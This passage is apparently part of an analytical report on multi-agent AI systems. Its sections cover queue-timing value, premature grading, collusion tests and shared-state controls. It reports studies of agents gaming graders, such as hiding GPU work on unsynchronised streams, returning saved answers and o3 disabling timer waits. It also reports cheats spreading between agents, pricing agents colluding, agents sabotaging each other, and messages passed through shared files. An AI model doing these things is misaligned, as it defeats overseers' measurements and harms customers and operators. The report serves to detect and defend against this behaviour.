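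If messages can shift any bid by up to δ and the seller can raise all bids by that amount, GEV is at least δ. The mathematics is sound, but the size of δ is an assumption. The paper's experiments cover how systems verify and pay for work but don't measure how far a message can move a bid. GEV is therefore a useful concept to test, but its dollar value hasn't been measured yet.

### Pricing a place in a job queue

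In a system without prices, the reviewer can use the same comparison with a random order. Let u be what an agent's owner gets from a run, in dollars, hours saved or deadlines met. The value of being first is:

`V = average u when first − average u in a random order`

Suppose agents A, B and C each need a shared machine for one hour to test their code, and only two hours remain before a deadline. Finishing on time is worth $300 to A's owner, $200 to B's and $100 to C's. If they use the machine in a random order, each agent has a two-in-three chance of finishing on time.

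| Owner | Random order | C always first |
|---|---|---|
| A's | $200 | $150 |
| B's | $133 | $100 |
| C's | $67 | $100 |
| Total | $400 | $350 |

Acting first gains C's owner $33 but costs the other two $83 between them, so the three together lose $50. In the currency pool, one buyer's gain equalled the other's loss. The reviewer should calculate both C's gain, which indicates how hard its owner might try to jump the queue, and the combined loss, which indicates how much prevention is worth.

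To get these numbers for a real queue, the reviewer can replay the same jobs in different orders, several times each, as in the earlier tests for timing faults. If there are too many orders to try, a random sample is enough. The reviewer then multiplies the result by how often the contest occurs. With 20 such deadlines a month, C's owner would gain about $667 and the others would lose about $1,667.

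The real gain is lower if C cannot influence its place, or if late jobs can finish the next morning at no cost. The largest estimates are worth checking by hand, because one badly priced job can distort the total, as the three token swaps did. A job can't be worth $10,000 to an owner who would have paid $50 to run it elsewhere.

The logs should include requests that the queue refused or that arrived too late. Both *Flash Boys 2.0* and the London study depended on records of losing attempts, which a log of completed jobs would omit. Repeated requests are another sign that someone values an early place. Mancino and Sevim describe two Ethereum-based networks, Base and Optimism, that usually serve requests in order of arrival and charge little for each one. In early 2025, bots making speculative attempts used over half of the networks' computing capacity while paying less than a quarter of the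 fees. A job queue could attract the same behaviour if requests are free, but then the number of requests wouldn't measure what a place is worth.

Acting later is sometimes better than acting first. One study in Mancino and Sevim's survey estimated that each second of delay was worth about 0.0065 ether to the validator building an Ethereum block, because more profitable transactions kept arriving. An agent that tests its code last may also learn from the failures of earlier jobs. The reviewer should therefore calculate the average result for every place in the queue.

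## Checking whether rewards are paid before the facts are in

An agent can also benefit from timing without racing anyone if the grader checks the results too early. In the shared-budget example, a grader that reads the ledger as soon as both agents finish would give them full marks despite the overspend.

A grader can make this mistake by reading the ledger while a payment is still going through, relying on a copy of the balance saved before the purchases, or counting a purchase that the finance office cancels the next morning. Each is a check-then-act gap, where the act is granting the reward.

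An agent that gets one undeserved pass by luck hasn't hacked anything, but training can turn luck into habit. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training makes whatever scored well more likely. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses what happens when the grader is sometimes wrong. If each accepted answer earns one point, the expected reward is:

`p = p_G + p_H`

Suppose a model gives a correct answer 60% of the time (p_G = 0.6) and a hack that the grader accepts 10% of the time (p_H = 0.1), for an average of 0.70 points. If it shifts to 50% correct answers and 30% accepted hacks, its average rises to 0.80, so training reinforces the change even though the model gives fewer correct answers. Cancelling a purchase the next morning does not change this if training has already used the score.

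### Programs that finished after the clock stopped

The clearest published cases involve programs for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the calculation in AI models. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write faster GPU programs by rewarding it for speed. They used the 250 tasks and timing method of KernelBench, a standard test for such programs.

A GPU takes its work from queues called streams, and several streams can run at once. KernelBench put a start marker and an end marker in the main stream and measured the time between them. Suppose a calculation takes 10 milliseconds. If the program moves it to a second stream, the main stream might reach its end marker after 1 millisecond, and the program looks ten times as fast as it is. KernelBench waited for all the GPU's work to finish before checking the answer, so the answer was correct, but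 that wait came after the timing had ended.

Early in the project, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) exploited this gap. Together the programs appeared to run 18 times as fast as the originals, a gain that Li and colleagues call entirely artificial.

The remedy is to stop the clock only after all the work has finished. Li and colleagues made the end marker wait for every stream the program had started, so the clock in the example would stop at 10 milliseconds. With this and other safeguards, the finished model's programs were on average 3.12 times as fast as the originals, with a median of 1.42 times.

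Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, found the same trick when they ran agents on 235 GPU problems for Nvidia. They rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, but most of these had nothing to do with delay:

| What the submission did | Number | Share of all submissions | How it misled the grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated with less precision | 259 | 6.4% | did easier work than the task required |
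| Replaced the timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | reported a false time |
| Hid work on an unsynchronized stream | 100 | 2.5% | finished after the clock stopped |
| Returned a saved answer | 67 | 1.6% | did the work before the clock started |

The remaining rejections involved rarer methods. Hidden streams and saved answers together make up about 28% of the rejections, assuming no submission appears in two rows.

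The 2.5% doesn't show that the problem had shrunk since CUDA-L1. Li and colleagues trained a model on the flawed score, so training reinforced any program that exploited it. Lin and colleagues ran agents against an evaluator that already looked for such programs, and they counted only the ones it caught.

### Work that a longer wait does not catch

Waiting for the work to finish helps only if the grader knows about all of it. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a test for Huawei's AI chips, restricts programs that use several streams because its software can't yet track every stream reliably. Lin and colleagues ban extra streams altogether, accepting that this rules out some legitimate ways of speeding up a program.

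In CUDA-L1, some programs returned a placeholder and did the calculation only after the timer had stopped, when the grader compared the answer with the correct one. Waiting for running work to finish would not have caught this because the calculation had not started, so Li and colleagues also required a finished answer before stopping the timer.

Saved answers cause the opposite problem, because the work is finished before timing starts. Lin and colleagues saw agents calculate a result once, during the correctness check, and copy it in every timed run. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), early runs sometimes showed speedups of more than 1,000-fold, and saved answers were one way a program could look fast and still pass. The defence is to change both the inputs and their location in memory between runs, so that a saved answer no longer matches.

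An agent may also be able to switch off the wait. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes such a case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 wrote a program that found the correct answer in the grader's memory and disabled the command that made the timer wait, so the program seemed to take almost no time. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) avoids this by running the timer in a separate process that the agent's program can't reach. It also times a complete AI system from request to response, so hidden work either adds to the measured time or leaves the output wrong.

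Telling agents not to cheat is a weaker defence. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* adds rules against cheating to every agent's prompt and treats them as necessary. But Li and colleagues found that changing the prompt was not enough, and METR found that such instructions had almost no effect on o3 on one task.

All these cases are direct evidence that AI-written programs exploit early grading. However, the delay is inside one machine, and no agent has to rely on another's outdated view. The problem involves several agents once they can see each other's scores. In SOL-ExecBench, the agents worked in rounds, and each new group could build on the valid programs from the previous round. A program that had wrongly passed would have become an example for the next group.

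### Agents that see an accepted cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested what agents do after seeing a teammate's undeserved pass. The study covers 17 experiments and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Software labelled code as accepted whenever it passed the visible tests.

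Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated themselves, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The difference between 7% and 94% exaggerates the effect of seeing the cheat, because 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. In a later experiment, Vaid planted cheats in the record instead of waiting for teammates to produce them. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%, and this 52-point rise is a better estimate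 of the effect of seeing a cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Where honest agents stayed silent, the overall cheating rate on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

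No code in these networks carried a label, so the cheating spread without any premature grade. The networks therefore test the effect of shared information rather than delay. The cheating did not extend to the second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### What a late reversal changes

The experiment closest to a delayed correction used three versions of the same record. In the first, the cheat was labelled accepted, and 96% of agents copied it. The second had an added line below the acceptance about an audit that had reversed it and a penalty the cheating agent had received, and 68% still copied the cheat. In the third, the cheat was labelled rejected from the start, and most agents still copied it.

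Even with the reversal, the rate was well above the 44% that Vaid measured when no cheat was visible. If the two experiments are comparable, the note removed about half of the extra cheating.

The acceptance and its reversal were both in the record when the agent opened it, so this experiment did not vary how late the correction came. In a live system, some agents would read the record before the audit and see only the acceptance. If half of them did, and they behaved as in the experiment, the overall copying rate would be:

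`0.5 × 96% + 0.5 × 68% = 82%`

The 68% is therefore likely to be a best case for this model and this kind of note, because it applies only if every agent reads the correction in time.

Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy. An acceptance may work as permission, and agents often mentioned it when they explained their choice. The record also shows agents how to cheat, because it includes code that passes a test every honest solution fails. Reversing the acceptance withdraws the permission, but agents can still see the code. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated.

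A correction also doesn't remove the cheat from an agent's context. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent removed most of the effect, although Vaid did not test this after a reversal.

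News of a penalty can deter agents much more when they don't need to learn how to break the rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing assistants. A regulation required them to use certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others. With weak enforcement, Grok 4.1 Fast followed the rule 8% of the time, but its compliance rose to 92% when it learned that another company had paid a fine. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 12% to 80%, while GLM 4.7 Flash barely changed. The cheaper suppliers were on the list from the start, so the agents didn't need to be shown how to break the rule. That may be why the news had more effect than Vaid's audit note, though the models and tasks also differed.

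Warnings follow a similar pattern. In one of Vaid's experiments, an honest agent told the team about the faulty test. 20% of agents then copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one labelled "accepted". Vaid concludes that a warning works before the system accepts a cheat and largely fails afterwards. This is plausible, but the experiment varied the label, not the order in which agents saw the warning and the acceptance.

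### Evidence that spread is not inevitable

The effect appeared in every OpenAI model Vaid tested and in two small open models, but not in Claude Opus 5.5, which never cheated. When Claude could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Another study ranks the developers' models in nearly the opposite order. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they cheated a flawed grader, then gave other models three to ten of the passing programs as examples. With examples from one of these sources, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 51.5% to 84.9% of its submissions, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 15% to 17%, and GPT-5.5 in less than 1%.

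GPT-5.5 was less resistant to cheating after a failure. When its first attempt failed and the grader returned the error, it then cheated in 14.5% of those cases with three examples and 24.9% with ten. A reviewer who tests only first attempts could miss this.

Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat will spread through a chain of agents that learn from each other's passing work:

`R = k × θ / u`

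Each agent sees k examples. An agent cheats with probability θ when exactly one of its examples is a cheat, and succeeds with probability u when none are. If a small share x of the examples are cheats, a share of about kx of the agents see one, and a fraction θ of those agents cheat. Cheats then make up about kxθ/u of the next set of passing programs, so their share is multiplied by R = kθ/u. Cheating grows if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

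Suppose k is 5 and θ is 10%. On easy tasks, where agents succeed 80% of the time, R is 0.63 because honest work displaces cheats among the examples. On hard tasks, where they succeed 30% of the time, R is 1.67. A second check that removes half the cheats and keeps all the honest work would cut R on the hard tasks to 0.83, but only if it finishes before the next agents read the examples.

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied ideas that spread between agents, such as a devotion to whales or a belief in AI supremacy. They found the spread relatively easy to stop, since a short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost immune. This is encouraging, but it may not apply to copied cheats, because a cheat gets an agent past a test it would otherwise fail, while adopting one of these ideas doesn't help it with its task. The agents also had the warning before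 they encountered the idea.

These experiments with shared records provide direct evidence about AI agents, but they mostly test how agents use shared information. The GPU cases test delay directly, but not how it affects other agents. An experiment could test both by letting some agents read an acceptance before it is reversed and others only afterwards, then comparing how often each group cheats.

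### Provisional and final scores

A score is provisional as long as something could still change it. *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran* describes an entry in a GPU programming contest that briefly led with a time of 1.203 milliseconds. The entry used a saved result instead of running the calculation while it was being timed. After its removal, the same entrant's accepted program took 39.976 milliseconds and ranked 27th. Anyone who checked the leaderboard before the removal saw a time about 33 times shorter than that.

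For each score, the reviewer notes what can still change and who may already have acted on it:

| Provisional result | What can still change it | Who may already have used it |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger is above zero | a payment still going through or a cancelled purchase | the training process that rewards the agent |
| A program ran in 1 millisecond | work still running on another stream | agents that build on the fastest program |
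| The code passed the visible tests | hidden tests or a reviewer's decision | teammates who read the shared record |
| A support ticket is closed | the customer reopens it | the coordinator that assigns the next ticket |

To measure how often rewards are premature, the reviewer can grade the same work twice, once at the usual time and once after all payments, tests and appeals have finished. If 12 of 200 passes turn into failures, 6% of the rewards were premature. If one agent's rate is much higher than that of others doing similar work, the reviewer has reason to examine what that agent did.

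Scores that look too good are worth checking by hand. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1* strongly recommends this even when every automated check has passed. For GPU programs, Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time the hardware allows and investigate any program that beats it. Runs with lower scores need checking too. When METR found cheating among o3's best runs on a task, it read all the other runs and found many more attempts, most of which had gone unnoticed because they failed.

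People and agents who judge the work should not see the provisional result. Hu and colleagues asked separate agents to decide whether code was genuine, and most accepted more cheats when they could see that the code had passed the flawed grader. Several coordinating agents that saw such passes also gave more tasks to the cheating agent than to an honest version of the same model.

Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. If teammates can't wait that long, the system can show them that a task is taken but hide the code and its score. If a pass is reversed anyway, the reviewer can use the read logs to find every agent that saw it and replace them with fresh ones.

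## Telling collusion from agents that merely act alike

If agents A and B keep overspending their shared budget by buying at the same moment, the purchase log looks the same whether or not they are colluding. They may be colluding tacitly, each having learned to count on the other, or they may be copies of one model that received the same instructions and started work together, with neither taking the other into account.

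Collusion and merely similar behavior call for different responses. Colluding agents react to one another, so changing what they see, or how soon they see it, can weaken the collusion or sometimes strengthen it. Agents that merely act alike will continue until someone changes their model, instructions or starting times. Most of the research concerns prices, which sellers can keep high either by colluding or by acting alike.

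### How long a price cut can stay hidden

Two agents sell the same product. While both keep their prices high, each earns C per period. An agent that undercuts the other earns D until the other notices. From then on, they compete and each earns N per period. Each agent weights next period's profit by δ relative to this period's, where δ is less than 1.

If the other agent notices after L periods, the cheater earns D for L periods and N in every later one. The weighted totals are:

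`colluding: C / (1 − δ)`

`cheating: [D × (1 − δ^L) + N × δ^L] / (1 − δ)`

Colluding pays at least as well as cheating when:

`δ^L ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)`

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the version with L = 1, where the other agent responds in the next period.

Suppose undercutting earns 100, colluding earns 50 and competing earns nothing, so the right-hand side is 0.5. With δ = 0.9, δ^6 is 0.53 and δ^7 is 0.48, so collusion survives a lag of six periods but not seven. More patient agents can tolerate much longer lags:

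| Weight on the next period (δ) | Longest lag that collusion survives |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 periods |
| 0.9 | 6 periods |
| 0.95 | 13 periods |
| 0.99 | 68 periods |

The lag's effect depends on its length in elapsed time, because δ depends on how long a period lasts. If two agents start changing their prices twice as often but still see each other's prices an hour late, L doubles, δ moves closer to 1, and δ^L stays the same. In this model, faster repricing doesn't help a cartel unless the agents also see each other's prices sooner.

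A price cut may also escape notice altogether. Keppo and colleagues call the chance of detection ρ, and the condition for a response in the next period becomes:

`δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ × (C − N))`

With the same profits and δ = 0.9, collusion needs at least an 11% chance that the other agent detects a cut.

*Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2013) shows that patient agents can also collude when news arrives at unpredictable times. If news takes up to six days, the agents can treat each day of the week as a separate game, so that Monday's price depends only on what happened on earlier Mondays, which everyone has seen by then. Each of the seven games works as if there were no lag, except that the weight on its next round falls from δ to δ^7. With δ = 0.9, δ^7 is just too low to sustain the collusion in the example.

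### When late reports strengthen a cartel

All of this assumes that the news is accurate when it arrives. An agent that sees only its own sales can't be sure why they fell. The other agent may have secretly cut its price, or customers may have stayed at home. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) found that when information is noisy in this way, reporting it sooner reduces the scope for cooperation between patient players. When players see each other's actions exactly, reporting sooner increases that scope, as in the condition above.

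False alarms reduce the profit from collusion. Suppose an agent gets a bad sales report in 20% of periods when both agents keep their prices high, and in 60% when the other has secretly cut its price. Both agents see the reports, and they start a price war after a bad one. A secret cut gains the cheater 50 but raises the chance of a war by 40 percentage points, so to deter cheating, a war must cost each agent at least 50 ÷ 0.4 = 125. Even when neither agent cheats, bad reports start a war 20% of the time, which costs each agent an average of 25 per period, or half its profit.

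Now suppose the reports arrive two at a time, and the agents start a war only if both are bad. Honest agents get two bad reports 4% of the time. One secret cut raises that to 12%, so the war must cost 50 ÷ 0.08 = 625. The average cost of false alarms is 4% of 625, which is again 25, but it now covers two periods instead of one. With p as the chance of a bad report when both agents are honest, q the chance when one cheats, g the gain from cheating once and T the number of reports in a batch, the average cost per period is:

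`(g / T) × p / (q − p)`

This arrangement depends on the delay. If the first report arrived early and was good, that batch could no longer trigger a price war, so both agents could safely cheat in the second period. The agents must also be patient enough for the larger punishment to deter them. Even a permanent price war is too weak to enforce the two-report rule at δ = 0.9, though it is sufficient at δ = 0.95.

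Whether delay helps or hinders collusion therefore depends on which information is delayed. Delaying exact posted prices makes cheating more attractive, but holding back noisy sales figures and releasing them in batches can make a cartel more stable. An operator who delays both may not know which effect will be larger.

### Experiments that changed the timing

No published study appears to have varied the delay between language-model agents that set prices. The closest is *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), which used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting against a partner who cooperates, but both do badly if both defect. Two agents could switch between cooperating and defecting every second for a minute, and each switch took between 0 and 20 seconds to reach the other. The researchers tested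 GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, with ten trials for each delay.

Cooperation was highest with no delay, fell sharply at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. The prompt mentioned the delay but did not suggest exploiting it. In one trial, an agent took the lack of retaliation as patience and defected again. Nishimoto and colleagues think a moderate delay makes defecting tempting and sets off rounds of retaliation, while a long delay leaves time for fewer rounds. The recovery may partly reflect the short trials, since a 20-second delay allows at most three exchanges in a minute. The researchers also gave the agents highly agreeable personalities, which made them quick to forgive.

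Two other studies used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of how profitable each price has been and usually picks the best. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) varied how often two sellers changed their prices at the same moment. When each seller saw the other's current price, collusion remained strong even if they never changed prices together. Collusion largely disappeared when each saw only the other's average price since its own last update, unless they usually changed prices together. The average mixed old prices with new ones, so it gave the sellers a less exact view of any price cut.

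Conjeaud and colleagues connect this to petrol prices. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time. Most academic studies of the rule point to higher prices and tacit collusion. Germany publishes current prices but doesn't require stations to change them together, and competition increased there. The two markets differ in other ways, and the sellers were companies, so the comparison is only suggestive for AI agents.

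In *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?*, Tadigotla (2026) varied the delay by showing sellers prices that were one or four steps old. The main planned test was whether older prices affected customers differently when sellers could also reprice less often, and 60 simulated markets per condition showed no clear difference. Sellers' average joint profit was 0.5% to 5% lower with the older prices in six of eight comparisons. The lag condition predicts this direction, but Tadigotla did not plan the profit comparison and warns against relying on raw differences between averages.

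### Language models that keep prices high

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, three to eight agents, each instructed to maximise its own profit, sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. When the agents could message each other privately, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One told the others in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

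The agreed price floors are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are harder to interpret, because agents with the same costs and goals could reach the same price independently, and competing sellers also match each other's prices. Anthropic does not report how far those prices were above the competitive level, or what happened when one agent deviated.

Private messages also increased collusion in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, a 2025 study in which agents acted as buyers and sellers. However, sellers that colluded more often earned less overall, so a high price doesn't prove that a cartel benefits its members.

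Keppo and colleagues measured the prices agents set when they could not communicate. Two agents running a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 settled at an average of $1.80, compared with a competitive price of $1.47 and a monopoly price of about $1.92. When the prompt told both agents to ignore future profits, they settled at $1.47. With one patient agent and one that ignored future profits, the average was $1.62. These results fit the lag condition, in which collusion requires both agents to value future profits.

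Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion broke down as the number of sellers grew, with four agents' prices only 11% above the competitive level. But that figure uses the competitive price for two sellers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calculates a competitive price of $1.33 for the same market with four sellers. The four agents' average price of $1.63 was about 23% above that, so the extra competitors reduced collusion less than the reported figure suggests.

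Results also vary greatly between models. In the two-seller markets of *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 priced above the competitive level in more than 98% of rounds, while most open models stayed near or below it. Under one prompt, Llama-3.1 8B sold below cost for most of its runs. Instructions also affect the results. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that repeatedly revising agents' prompts to raise profits led to steadier prices and more stable tacit collusion.

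### How alike copies of one model can be

Copies of a model often make the same choice even when they have many options. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, 30 agents came online together, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, more than half the agents chose one of two kinds of program. In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title.

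Acting alike can harm the agents themselves. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Every agent sent rapid, repeated requests to get its own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. No agent gained from this, so it doesn't look like collusion.

A reviewer can estimate how much agreement to expect from similarity alone by running each agent separately and recording its choices. If 60% of isolated agents choose the same price, two of them will both choose it 36% of the time, three will do so 22% of the time, and eight less than 2% of the time. If eight agents match in nearly every round, independent choices are unlikely to explain it. The agents may still be following the same simple rule without colluding, such as copying the lowest price on the board.

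Similarity between agents can explain why their prices are equal, but not why they are high. Copies of Llama-3.1 8B presumably resemble one another as much as copies of Claude do, yet the Llama copies priced below cost. High prices need a further cause, which could be the model's pricing tendencies or the agents' reactions to each other.

### Shared files as a message channel

Copies of one model can also end up fighting. Anthropic gave three agents the job of rewriting the same program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about one another. Each agent saw its work disappear without seeing the instructions behind the changes. In every model that Anthropic tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were impeding them on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model:

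| Model | How the conflicts ended |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | most ended by force or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | most settled within two hours |
| Mythos 5 | 98% ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had first won by force |

In many of the episodes that ended well, the agents worked out that the others simply had conflicting instructions. They left apologies and explanations in shared files or in the notes attached to code changes, agreed to stop, and asked a human to decide.

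Those files were meant for work, but they also served as a message channel. The public listings board played a similar role for the pricing agents, and cheating can spread among programming agents through a shared record of submissions. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI agents in a 2026 security incident communicated through shared storage that nobody had intended for messages. Turning off an agent's messaging tool therefore doesn't cut it off from other agents if they can still read anything it writes.

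Anderson also argues that a problem that affects one copy of a model is likely to affect other copies in the same situation. Software that monitors a group of agents should therefore run on a different model, ideally from another developer, so that it is less likely to fail in the same way.

### Hiding prices and mixing models

Hiding agents' prices from each other makes a large difference in practice, though it should make little if the agents choose alike without regard to one another. When Keppo and colleagues hid a rival's price history from one agent, the average price fell from 22% above the competitive level to 7% above it. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, changed one feature of their pricing agents at a time. The two changes that lowered prices the most were hiding rival prices and replacing the full history with a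 summary. Asking for a set of probabilities instead of a single price had little effect.

In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents that had full histories and could see rival prices discussed the rival in 96% to 99% of their notes, compared with 3% to 6% for agents that had summaries and couldn't see those prices. Each version had five runs and the results varied widely, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

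When sellers can see each other's prices, prices can rise even if one seller cannot plan. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent with a simple program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every period without one. From period 3, the agent matched the program's price exactly. Equal prices split the customers between them, so the program kept making sales and raising its price, and the agent followed. Both reached the maximum allowed price in period 21. This was a single run, but it shows how an agent that copies the prices it sees can produce the same result as a cartel.

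Mixing models tests similarity more directly. Lee put small, cheap models from four developers into markets with four sellers, sometimes all the same and sometimes mixed, and ran each combination 20 times. The profit measure below is 0% for full competition and 100% for a monopoly:

| Model used by all four sellers | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|
| Claude | 79% |
| Gemini | 72% |
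| DeepSeek | 24% |
| GPT | none |

The GPT agents raised their prices above the monopoly level and lost so many sales that the extra profit disappeared. A reviewer who looks only at profits would miss the overcharging.

Agents built on different models can also keep prices high. Mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than markets with one model. Adding Gemini, which opened at the highest price, tended to increase collusion, while adding Claude, which followed its rivals' prices down, tended to reduce it. Only the market with one seller from each developer was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a large model with a smaller one left prices 21% above the competitive level.

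The division of profits in Lee's mixed markets suggests that no agent was enforcing the high prices very strictly. Gemini did the most to raise them but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which priced a few cents lower. Once a market had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about one time in five.

### Forcing one agent to cut its price

The clearest way to tell collusion from merely similar behavior is to make one agent cheat and see what the others do. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and let both markets continue. Both used the same random numbers, so differences between them came almost entirely from the cut. Suppose both sellers charge $2.00 and one is forced down to $1.80. If the other seller then charges $1.80 in the copy but still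 $2.00 in the original, it has matched the whole cut.

Even without collusion, a seller that cares only about current profit lowers its price when a rival does. In this market, it would match 29% to 44% of the rival's cut. As evidence of collusion, Tran and Yu look for a stronger response that also makes the rival's cut unprofitable.

They used the test on a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, after training it in two different ways. Some copies had trained against a seller that always repeated their last price, and others against one that often undercut them. The researchers then paired each trained model with a copy of itself:

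| Trained against | Profit compared with competition | Response to a 10% cut | Did the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller that copies prices | 1.50 times | none | yes |
| A seller that undercuts | 1.49 times | matched in full | no |

Both pairs charged twice their costs in nearly every period, so nobody could have used prices or profits to tell them apart. The agents in the first pair had learned to keep prices high because cutting them used to bring a cut in return, but they had never met a rival that cut first and so had never learned to respond. The second pair had learned to match cuts, and this happened to protect the high price. The protection was weak, since it held in only four of nine training runs and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

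Of nine language-model pricing agents given instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. It matched a 10% cut, although it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Other models wrote about price wars in up to 16% of responses but never waged one. An agent's written plans are therefore poor evidence of how it will respond to a rival's price cut.

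Tran and Yu also multiplied every price and cost by ten, which should leave a real cartel's price at the same relative position between the competitive and monopoly prices. That position changed in six of seven tests with open models, which suggests that the models were setting prices out of habits tied to particular numbers. For example, one trained model always charged its cost plus half a unit, whatever the currency.

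Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should focus on high prices, since customers pay them whatever the cause. That is reasonable for measuring harm, but an operator also needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. Delaying or hiding rivals' prices can weaken a cartel that depends on noticing price cuts, but it has no effect on an agent that always charges twice its costs.

The forced cut can also show the effect of delay, which none of these pricing experiments with language models has measured. The reviewer would copy the market several times, force the same cut in each copy, and let the other agents see it after one, three or seven periods. If those agents enforce the high price, they should respond later as the delay grows, and cheating should become more profitable. If they follow a fixed rule, their prices will be the same in every copy. If an agent in live use can't be copied,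 the reviewer needs a test market that reproduces what the agent normally sees.

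## Choosing how to control simultaneous reads and writes

An operator can hide rivals' prices from a pricing agent, but agents that share a budget or a code repository need to see each other's changes. The designer therefore has to control how those agents read and write. The simplest methods limit what agents share, while more elaborate ones let agents work at the same time and deal with conflicts afterwards. It makes sense to start with the simplest method and stop at the first one that protects the rule at stake.

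### Removing the sharing

Agents can't conflict over something that only one of them uses. A designer can give each agent its own files, or split a shared budget into separate allowances. If agents A and B from the earlier example get $500 each, they can't overspend the $1,000, however old their information is. But neither can make its $700 purchase, although the whole budget would cover one such purchase. *Global Coherence* (2026) describes the same problem of one agent being unable to borrow what another leaves unused.

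Having each agent check its own spending does not enforce a shared budget. As *Global Coherence* points out, adding more checks between the agents doesn't help either, because neither agent's view contains the total. One party has to enforce the limit, either by setting an allowance for each agent or by running a single ledger that checks the total at every payment.

Allowances must also hold when one agent delegates work to another. In *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, an agent that delegates work also hands over part of its budget. The library deducts that amount from the delegating agent's budget, so the two agents can't spend the same allowance. An early version let agents increase their own budgets by handing over negative amounts, but the next version fixed this.

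Having agents write to separate parts of the state is enough when no rule applies across those parts and no agent relies on something another agent changes. The agents on the Kubernetes cluster wrote to separate items but met neither condition.

### Allowing only additions

Agents can safely share some data if they only ever add to it. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) presents the CALM ("consistency as logical monotonicity") theorem, which states that a program can run consistently on several machines without coordination if and only if it is monotonic.

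Consistent here means that the program gives the same result whatever order messages arrive in. Coordination means messages that the machines need only to agree on something, such as whether all the data has arrived. A program P is monotonic if extra input never removes any of its output:

`if S ⊆ T, then P(S) ⊆ P(T)`

S and T are sets of facts, and T contains everything in S.

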